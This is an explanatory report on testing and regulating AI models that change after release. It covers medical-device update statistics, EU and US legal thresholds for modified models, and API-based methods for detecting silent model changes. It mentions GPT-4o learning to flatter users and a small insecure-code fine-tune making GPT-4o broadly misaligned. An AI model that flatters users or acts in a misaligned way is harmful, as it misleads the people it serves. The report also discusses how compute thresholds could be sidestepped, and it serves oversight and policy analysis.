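- Do the same, but allow more tests after a version has proved clearly better than earlier ones.

In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. It switched which measure got worse each time, so every pair of updates made the device 1.25 points worse on both. In another, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. In a third, each proposed version was 4 points better than the last approved one on both measures. The table gives sensitivity in per cent, averaged over 50 runs.

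| Policy | Steady decline (final) | Ups and downs (final) | Rapid improvement (average over time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Test against the first version | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Test against the latest version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| Test against all, limited mistakes | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
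| Test against all, more tests after success | 77.7 | 79.9 | 75.7 |

Testing against the latest version produced bio-creep. When the proposed updates got steadily worse, this policy approved about nine of them on average and lost about 7 points of both sensitivity and specificity. Testing against the first version prevented this but performed badly when the quality of the proposals went up and down. It approved about 42 updates and ended 5 points below the policies that kept the earlier gains.

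A fixed anchor therefore protects only the original standard. If a device improves from 70 to 80 per cent sensitivity, a 5-point margin around the first version would let it fall back to 65. Comparing each update with every approved version raises the minimum to 75. That combination gave good results in both of the harder simulations, but it delayed approval of some real improvements. When improvement was rapid, average sensitivity was 2 to 4 points lower than with the simpler tests or no test.

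Afdideh and colleagues built a system for checking updates and tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After they contaminated the model's training data with records from another hospital, its sensitivity was 70.2 per cent, compared with 72.3 per cent for the original. The drop exceeded their tolerance of 1.5 points, so the system sent the update for clinical review. But the version just before it had a sensitivity of 80.9 per cent, so the latest update had lowered sensitivity by almost 11 points, while also reducing false alarms. With a slightly wider tolerance, a comparison with the original alone would have missed this larger drop.

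Anthropic's safety policy also needs a reference version to compare new versions with, but it has to catch rises in dangerous abilities. The strictest reference for that is the least capable version that evaluators have fully tested, whereas for a quality that should not fall, it is the best version so far.

### Spreading the chance of error over many tests

Every test also has some chance of letting through an update that is worse than the rule allows. Medical statisticians often set this chance at 5 per cent. That is tolerable for a single decision, but suppose a manufacturer proposes 50 harmful updates and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, and on average two or three would get through. A manufacturer of lung scanners might need years to propose 50 updates, but Cursor's Tab model can go through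 50 versions in three or four days.

The manufacturer can limit this risk with an error budget, which sets an acceptable risk for the whole series of updates and divides it among the tests. With a total of 5 per cent and 50 tests, each test is allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of approving a harmful update, and the chance of approving at least one of 50 harmful updates falls to just under 5 per cent. If the manufacturer also wants an 80 per cent chance of approving a good update, the usual sample-size formula gives about 2.5 times as many patients per test as when each test is allowed a 5 per cent risk.

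A product that never stops changing would eventually use up any fixed budget. Feng and colleagues avoid this by applying the budget to a moving period of 15 rounds of testing. The manufacturer uses part of the budget when it starts a test and gets it back when the test drops out of the period. In their simulations, the expected number of bad approvals had to stay below 0.2 in each period, or at most about one every 75 rounds.

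Whether that is safe depends on how long a round lasts. If a manufacturer proposes one version a month, 75 rounds take more than six years. At the five-hour cycle that Cursor uses for its Composer model, they take 16 days. An error budget for a product like Composer would have to specify a period of time as well as a number of tests. Otherwise, the company could release more bad versions to users just by working faster.

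Feng and colleagues also doubt that an automatic policy can run forever, because keeping the error rate low would eventually mean rejecting too many good updates. They suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years, while the automatic policy handles small updates in between. Each new series of updates would then start from a version that people have examined thoroughly, much as Anthropic's full assessments used to set a new reference point.

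### Why the test data must be fresh

Statistical guarantees also fail when a developer keeps using the same test. The FDA defines test data as data that the algorithm never sees in training, and says they should generally come from different hospitals or clinics. But a developer can learn from a test without training on it, by trying many versions and releasing the one that scores best.

A company might test 20 new versions of Fibresolve that all have the same true sensitivity as the first, 41 per cent. If their mistakes on the 83 patients with the disease were independent, the best version would score about 51 per cent by luck alone. Real versions share most of their mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the highest score would still go to the version that was luckiest on those patients.

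Nothing suggests that Imvaria did this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a single planned change, trained on other patients. But they tested both versions on the group that the company had used to get the first version authorised, which they list as a limitation. They also argue that a locked set of known cases is much more efficient than a new clinical study for each revision. That is fair for the first revision, but by the tenth, the company would know a great deal about which kinds of change do well on those 300 people.

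Feng and colleagues test a new version only on data collected after the manufacturer has proposed it, so nobody can have chosen the version to fit the data. Fresh data also better reflect changes in the world. A locked device can become less accurate because a hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients, and an old test set won't reveal the decline. The FDA's database of adverse events won't reveal it either because, as Afdideh and colleagues note, nobody has to report a gradual decline.

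Changing conditions also undermine the error budget. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods control the error rate only if the data keep coming from the same distribution. Feng and colleagues had tested this with versions whose accuracy rose and fell over time. When the versions rose and fell at different times, one that was worse on average could look better during its test. Average sensitivity was 68.7 per cent with the error budget and 71.2 per cent with no updates.

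It is probably best to keep an old test set for comparing all versions over time and to use new cases for each release decision. Testing every version on the same cases shows how much the device has changed, while the new cases show whether it works on the patients doctors are seeing now.

### From a single task to a general-purpose model

The statistics apply to chatbots more easily than the plans do. Feng and colleagues judge a model only by its results, so it doesn't matter whether it is a simple formula or a huge neural network. They also allow for a developer that proposes bad updates, whether by mistake or for profit. A fixed reference, a shared error budget and fresh questions would improve almost any series of tests that an AI company runs. If Cursor tested every version of Composer on the same benchmark, for instance, it would use that benchmark about 34 times a week, and the scores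 would gradually become less trustworthy.

But these methods work only where success can be measured. Fibresolve answers one question about one type of scan, and for 94.7 per cent of the test patients, surgeons had taken tissue that could help settle the diagnosis. There is no comparable way to check a chatbot's advice about a marriage. When OpenAI used users' approval as a substitute measure, GPT-4o learned to flatter them. It is easier to check whether a program written by a chatbot runs, or whether the model refuses to help with a bioweapon. A company could set an anchor and an error budget for each of those tasks today.

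Medical outcomes can also be hard to measure, so the contrast is not absolute. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer in which researchers must wait up to 30 months to learn whether a prediction was right, and the prediction may change what doctors do in the meantime. A good average can also hide poor results in one group of patients. Both versions of Fibresolve identified only 11.8 per cent of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still normal or nearly normal. But researchers knew to check this group because doctors already know that mild disease is harder to see.

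A general-purpose model has far more measures to watch, which makes a harmless update more likely to fail at least one test. Suppose a company requires each update to pass a non-inferiority test on 20 measures. If a harmless update has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 12 per cent chance of passing all 20. The company can fix this by using about twice as many test cases for each measure.

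The other problem is that an update has to be better on only one measure and can be worse, within a margin, on the rest. With two measures, the manufacturer in the simulation needed two updates to make the device worse on both. If an AI model were judged on 20 measures, a single update could improve coding and lose almost the full margin on the other 19. A company would therefore need narrow margins for the properties that matter most to safety, and it should not count a gain in usefulness in favour of an update that weakens them.

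More data can't help with a property that nobody has listed. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that no profile of capabilities and propensities can fully predict how a model will behave. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes, for example, might have stayed within its margin on every listed measure.

Writing the plan itself would be even harder. A device manufacturer can describe a change in a sentence, such as adding lung capacity to the inputs, and can expect the device to keep doing the same job. OpenAI could have described its plan for a "Nerdy" personality just as briefly, but the description would not have covered the model's references to goblins. The FDA's approach depends on keeping a device within its intended use, and a model that people use for homework, medical advice and software has no comparable boundary. If the model also adapts to each user, the provider would need to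 apply the plan to millions of versions, few of which would produce enough data for a non-inferiority test.

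## How EU and US law treats a modified model

The European Union has a rule much like the FDA's for AI systems used for sensitive tasks, such as ranking job applicants. Under its separate rules for general-purpose models, a company can train its own model further for years without legally creating a new one, but another company that trains the same model far enough takes on legal duties of its own. California requires a report on any substantially changed model and leaves large developers to explain what they count as substantial.

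### One model for life

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that puts it on the market under its own name. Every provider must publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model. If training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, which is risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

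The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how these duties apply to a model that changes. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives it its general abilities, and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The Commission chose this definition because developers compress models, merge their weights and train small models on the output of large ones, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

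On this view, OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o were versions of the same model, assuming that the company never repeated the pre-training. A provider still has to keep the documentation current and assess systemic risk for as long as the model exists. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. But its guidelines set no step limit for a provider's own updates, and they don't specify how large an update must be to require a new assessment.

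The broad definition also extends a grace period to every later version of a model. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. A company that released a model in July 2025 and has retrained it every day since still has until then, even if the current version has little in common with the original.

### When another company becomes the provider

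The Commission applies a different test when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. The modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) emphasises that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

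The threshold is a fraction because training compute grows with the size of the model. For many language models, compute is roughly *C* = 6*PD*, where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Training on the same documents therefore takes 100 times as much compute for a model 100 times as large. A fixed number of operations would cover light retraining of a large model but exclude heavy retraining of a small one. With a fraction, *P* cancels out, so a modifier crosses the threshold by using more than a third as much data as the original developer.

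If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. The Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose at roughly 10²³ operations.

A company that passes the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it used. However, if the original model poses systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee what so much extra training will do. Few modifications are this large today, and the Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as exceptional.

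It isn't always clear who modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, the weights usually stay on the provider's computers, and the Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding who made the change. If an assistant learns from its users on its developer's servers, the changes would probably count as the developer's own, even if all the experience it learned from came from users.

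### Updates under the Code of Practice

Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Each company that signs the code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit. In the report, the company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable.

Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies run light evaluations at trigger points they choose, based on measures such as elapsed time, training compute or the number of people with access. They do a full risk assessment before release. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* notes that they must do another before each update to a Model Report.

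A company must update the report when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. A material change in the model's capabilities or propensities can be such a reason, whether it comes from more training, new tools or longer thinking time. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the full assessment before it releases the changed model.

This is the closest thing to a step limit in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The company has to ask whether the justification in its last report still holds for the model it is running now. That is a sensible reference point, because small changes since the report add up. The weakness is that the company itself decides what is material.

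For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if, for example, a more capable model will replace the current one within a month or the model hasn't changed since the last report, though the second exception could never apply to a product that learns from use.

### High-risk systems that keep learning

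The Act's strictest rules for permitted uses apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, education, law enforcement and some regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a substantially modified system counts as new and needs another assessment, although general EU product guidance lets the provider reuse tests on anything the change didn't affect. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, that company becomes the provider. The definition does not depend on compute, and Recital 128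 of the Act gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and described them in the technical documentation. As with an FDA plan, the system has to stay within the limits the provider set.

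Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide promotions, gives it attendance records and adds a tool that analyses videos of candidates, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. It is much less clear whether a change qualifies if the retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath. The answer depends largely on what the original assessment covered, so providers have an incentive to describe future changes as broadly as they can. The FDA discourages this by recommending short, specific lists of changes. Schnurr suggests that regulators publish examples of changes that do and don't qualify, as the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group has done for software in medical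 devices.

An update made under one system's plan can also cause problems in another system. For example, a hospital uses software that estimates each patient's risk from an operation. The vendor updates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for older people. But a separate system on the ward uses those estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The ward system's vendor tested it with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

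Schnurr says that changing a safeguard, such as by replacing a filter, can alter a system's risk. On that view, switching off classifiers, as happened with Anthropic's bioweapons filters, could count as modifying a high-risk system even though it wouldn't cross any compute threshold. The scheme is hard to apply to chatbots, however, because most never go through a conformity assessment and so have no assessed version to compare changes against.

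It is also unclear when an update first reaches the market. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr points out that companies often try new versions on some of their users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and that nobody has settled how the exemption applies to such trials. If a trial counts as a release, the duties may apply to every version a company tries on the public; otherwise they apply only to the version it adopts.

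None of the rules on substantial modification applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through a regulation that Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates to 8 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now fine a provider of such a model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

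High-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* notes that the cut-off for this exemption remains 2 August 2026 despite the postponement. The owner of an older system can therefore stay exempt by changing it very little, or in steps that each look insignificant.

### Substantial changes in American law

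California's main AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

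California's legislature did not define "substantially modified". A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Wilson Sonsini lists these criteria among the framework's required contents. The developer thus decides how large a change requires a new report, but it must publish its rule and follow it, or the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. These obligations make the rule stronger than a voluntary trigger like Anthropic's, but it is weaker than an FDA plan because no agency has to accept the criteria first.

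The 10²⁶ operations set by the legislature include the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a model can become a frontier model after its release. The wording is less clear about a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model. If the original compute counts towards that company's total, even a small amount of fine-tuning could bring the company under the law, whereas in the EU the fine-tuning would have to use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

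Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes this duty as "rolling". The summaries can cover changes that the public hasn't seen yet. According to the National Law Review, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend updates, so it could propose a definition of substantial modification.

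New York modelled the final version of its RAISE Act largely on SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A shorter deadline helps once an update has gone wrong, but it doesn't require anyone to test the update beforehand. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits are triggered by the calendar and have the advantage that outsiders do the checking.

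A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement under which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose how the arrangement works. The public therefore doesn't know whether an update to a model already on sale counts as a release.

### A model that trains every day

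These rules can treat the same change differently, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company called Alder releases a model called Juniper, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, on 1 January 2027. From that day, Alder updates Juniper's weights daily, and each update uses 0.1 per cent of the original training compute. This is 2 × 10²³ operations, twice the Commission's benchmark for an entire general-purpose model.

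Alder is a large developer that has signed the Code of Practice. In one version of the example, Alder does the daily training itself. In the other, a customer called Birch does it on its own copy of the weights.

| Date | Extra training so far | Duty | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 0.1% | Model Report in the EU, transparency report in California | Alder |
| Mid-January | 1.4% | Notice to the Commission, if Birch has already planned the year's training | Birch |
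| 1 April | 9.1% | Summary of internal risk assessments to California | Alder |
| 1 July | 18.2% | Updated Model Report | Alder |
| 30 November | 33.4% | Duties as provider of a model with systemic risk | Birch |
| 2 December | 33.6% | High-risk rules, if Birch uses Juniper for recruitment | Birch |
| During 2028 | More than 36.5% | Independent audit in Illinois | Alder |

EU law never treats Juniper as a new model, even after three years, when Alder's daily training will have used more compute than the original run. Alder must assess Juniper continuously and report at least twice a year, or sooner if the risks change materially.

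In California, how often Alder must publish a transparency report depends on its own definition of a substantial modification. If it compares each version with the previous day's, it may never publish another report. If it promises a report whenever extra training since the last one reaches 10 per cent of the original compute, it will publish one every 100 days. SB 53 does not require Alder to choose the second definition.

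The federal arrangement would be hard to apply in either case. If the government had 30 days with each daily version, it would always be examining about 30 versions at once, and customers would be using a version that trailed Alder's latest by 3 per cent of the original compute. If only the first release counted, the government would examine Juniper only once.

Birch reaches 33.3 per cent on day 333 and passes the one-third threshold on day 334. It may have to notify the Commission much earlier, because a provider must do so within two weeks of learning that a model *will* meet the threshold. A company that has already scheduled a year of daily training knows this from the start, while one that decides each morning whether to continue could reasonably wait.

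The date also depends on what Alder has disclosed. If Birch can't find out or estimate how much compute went into Juniper, its threshold falls to a third of 10²⁵ operations, which it passes on day 17. Its duties would then begin more than ten months earlier. Even with good information the date is uncertain, because the Commission accepts estimates of training compute with a 30 per cent margin of error. If Birch knew the original figure exactly but its estimate of its own training compute was off by up to 30 per cent, the true crossing could fall anywhere from day 257 to day 477.

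If Birch sells Juniper as a recruitment tool, the amount of training no longer matters. From 2 December 2027, Juniper must have a conformity assessment. If that assessment covers the daily learning and sets limits on it, Birch does not need a new assessment as long as Juniper stays within those limits. Otherwise, a single update of 0.1 per cent could be a substantial modification.

### The case for counting only the first run

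A rule that counted only the first large training run would be simpler, because it would settle a model's legal status once and the company wouldn't have to recount after every update. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that compute suits regulators because a company can estimate it before training, an inspector can verify it later, and the cost of reaching a high threshold keeps small firms and universities outside the rules. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run, because later stages have traditionally used far less compute.

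The alternative can be complicated. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider working out whether its model has reached 10²⁵ operations must include the compute it used to generate private training data. If it generated 100 examples and kept the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. It can leave out the compute used for evaluations, failed experiments and training a separate model that scores answers.

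Some products, such as Cursor's Composer, learn from their users. The guidelines don't specify whether the compute that Composer uses to write code for customers counts as generating training data or merely as running the product. Running a widely used model can eventually take several orders of magnitude more compute than training it, so the answer could greatly change how much compute is counted.

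### Ways around a compute threshold

The most serious objection to the one-third threshold is that harmful changes can be tiny. The annex to the Commission's guidelines includes a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, so another company would need to train it on more than 12 trillion to pass the threshold. Betley's team made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example had 500 tokens, the whole dataset would have 3 million, or one four-millionth of the 12 trillion. The Commission calls the threshold indicative and says it will judge each case on its facts, so it could still find that a small modification was significant. But a modifier that follows the Commission's published advice would have no reason to expect this.

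Companies could also divide the training. If 100 firms shared Juniper's daily updates equally, each working on its own copy, each firm would take 91 years to exceed the one-third threshold. Alternatively, one firm could add 30 per cent and hand the modified model to another, which adds 30 per cent more. The guidelines have no explicit rule for adding up the work of successive modifiers.

Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the large model, so the small one can acquire some of its abilities with little counted compute.

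Fixed thresholds also go out of date. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. At that rate, algorithms would improve 16-fold in three years, and a company could use about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that once took 10²⁶. That is below even the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The Commission can adjust that threshold, but it would have to keep doing so.

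California considered a compromise in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have treated a covered model as a distinct model after fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Juniper would reach that point after 150 days. The rule would have prompted a new review then, but it would have missed the insecure code, as the one-third threshold does.

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) thinks that learning in use could be "the nail in the coffin" for rules based on individual models, because there might be at least as many models as users. Such learning would also separate control from expertise. In one example, a developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate, a software firm adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent caused the problem but is least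 able to test for it. Regulating AI companies instead of their models wouldn't fully solve this, since the important change happens after the model has left the company.

These objections are stronger against using compute to decide when someone must test a model again than against using it to decide which companies the law should cover. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends it mainly for the latter, as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny. For changes after release, Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might monitor individual copies continuously, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy, or regulate how developers allow their models to change. The EU's exemption for predetermined changes already takes the second approach, but only for high-risk systems.

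## Detecting a changed model through its public interface

The EU and California mostly let a company decide when a change to its model is large enough to report. Outsiders can also look for changes by sending a model the same prompts at different times and comparing the answers. They usually do this through an API, an interface that lets a program send prompts to a model and receive its answers. The cheapest method can detect a single small training step and costs about 14 cents a year to run every hour, but it reveals very little about whether the change matters.

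### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The table shows some of the revised results.

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a puzzle about digits | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21.0% | 5.0% |
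| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code that passed its tests as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same code with any extra text removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |

Many people took the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the original maths test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite", usually without doing the division needed to check. The study had also counted the June snapshot's code as a failure when it didn't run because of the formatting marks the snapshot put around it.

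In the revised study, half the numbers were composite and the March snapshot still scored 84 per cent. This can be consistent with the critics' result because the two tests used different sets of composite numbers. The critics left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where about 95 per cent of composites have such a factor. A model that detected small factors and otherwise answered "prime" would fail the critics' test and do well on the revised one.

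Other figures in the revised study support the critics. When the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning, the June snapshot was slightly better at counting happy numbers than the March one (32.0 against 27.0 per cent). Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March score by 56.6 points but the June score by only 3.2, because the June snapshot did not follow the request. Most of the apparent loss of ability was therefore a change in how the model tended to respond. The critics acknowledged that such a change could still break products that businesses had built around the old behaviour.

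Chen and colleagues also gave each GPT-3.5 snapshot the opinion survey twice to check how often its answers changed. Between the two runs, 2.8 per cent of answers changed for the March snapshot and 7.0 per cent for the June snapshot, compared with 27 per cent between the two snapshots. Later methods all depend on some version of this comparison between variation within one snapshot and differences between snapshots.

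OpenAI had labelled the two GPT-4 snapshots in the study, so the change in the model was already known. An alias such as gpt-5-chat-latest doesn't identify the snapshot behind it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-5-chat-latest twice, two months apart, in long conversations with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The balance between harmful and helpful responses reversed, although the model's name stayed the same.

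### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a standard one in statistics, deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. One sample comes from the endpoint. The other is a reference, which can be the original weights, if they are public, or the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test has four steps:

1. Collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sources.
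2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and work out the share of positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. Average this share for pairs within the reference sample, pairs within the endpoint's sample, and pairs with one answer from each.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third.

If answers from the same source match at 40 per cent of positions and answers from different sources match at 37 per cent, the statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.06. It should be close to zero for identical models. To check whether 0.06 could be due to chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the statistic each time. If fewer than 1 per cent of these splits give 0.06 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

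The method needs only the text of the answers. In simulations it detected a typical alteration, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save money, 77.4 per cent of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The answers from Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

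Each audit cost less than a dollar, but monitoring one endpoint hourly for a year would cost about $146 at GPT-4.1's price.

### Watching the probabilities of the next token

A model's text doesn't show the probability the model gave to each possible next token, but some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x", ask for one token and record these log-probabilities.

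The log-probabilities vary from one request to the next, partly because a server processes each request together with whatever others have arrived. So the auditor sends the prompt about ten times before a possible change and ten times after it. For each token, the auditor averages the log-probability within each set of responses and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic is the mean of these differences. If one token's average goes from −0.5 to −0.6 and another's from −2.0 to −1.7, the statistic is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. Again, shuffling the responses between the two sets shows how often chance would produce a value that large.

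An irrelevant prompt works because training usually adjusts all of a model's weights, so training on cookery can slightly alter the reply to "x". To measure how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that creates 58 altered versions of a downloadable model. Some have had between 1 and 512 steps of fine-tuning, each on one example. Others have had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to them. The score is the chance that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

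Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 overall and reliably detected one step of ordinary fine-tuning. It did poorly at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. One LoRA step moved a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. This is a serious gap because companies commonly customise models with LoRA.

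The method also needs an API that reports log-probabilities, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. A provider can also start requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, during the study, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

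*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. The method also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the highest-scoring token.

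If the scores of the two leading tokens differ by *g* and the temperature is *T*, the higher-scoring one has probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*g*/*T*)), ignoring all other tokens. When the scores are tied, each token has a probability of 50 per cent at any temperature above zero. If an update then gives one token a lead of 0.01, its probability rises to only 50.25 per cent at the ordinary temperature of 1, which nobody would notice, but to 99.995 per cent at a temperature of 0.001. However, a low temperature hides the change completely if one token was already well ahead, because the model gives the same answer before and after the update.

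Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round the scores and servers introduce small variations, so near-ties behave like ties. To find them, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. The auditor then collects 50 reference answers to each of five of these border inputs, and three new answers to each at every later check.

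The statistic is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's share. If the reference answers split evenly between "A" and "B" and all three new answers are "A", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The auditor averages the distance over the five prompts.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Hourly checks for a year | TinyChange score |
|---|---|---|---|
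| Maths questions from a standard benchmark | Text | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Text, at very low temperature | $2.20 | 0.90 |

All costs are at GPT-4.1 prices. The score for border inputs comes from a larger version of the benchmark with nine models instead of five, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Model equality testing scores low because the changes in the benchmark are tiny, but it nearly always detects when a provider swaps in a different model.

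### What the field studies found

In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with downloadable weights. This surprised them because users might expect a published model to stay the same.

Most of the endpoints served such models, however, so a comparison of rates is fairer. The other three changes were at xAI and Microsoft's Azure. If the endpoints of those two companies and OpenAI represent the closed models, closed models had about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint a year and the rest had 1.1. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes, but the study's OpenAI example is a dated snapshot, and its stability doesn't show that an alias like gpt-5-chat-latest is also stable.

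The providers confirmed none of the 37. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four of them about the earlier cases. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply.

The border-input study covered 131 endpoints, serving 78 models from 34 providers, solely to measure how common border inputs are. Between 73 and 78 per cent of the endpoints had at least one, depending on how thoroughly the researchers searched. They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirms one of these changes in its changelog. On 29 January 2026, it redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion weights. Two of the other changes might be similar replacements.

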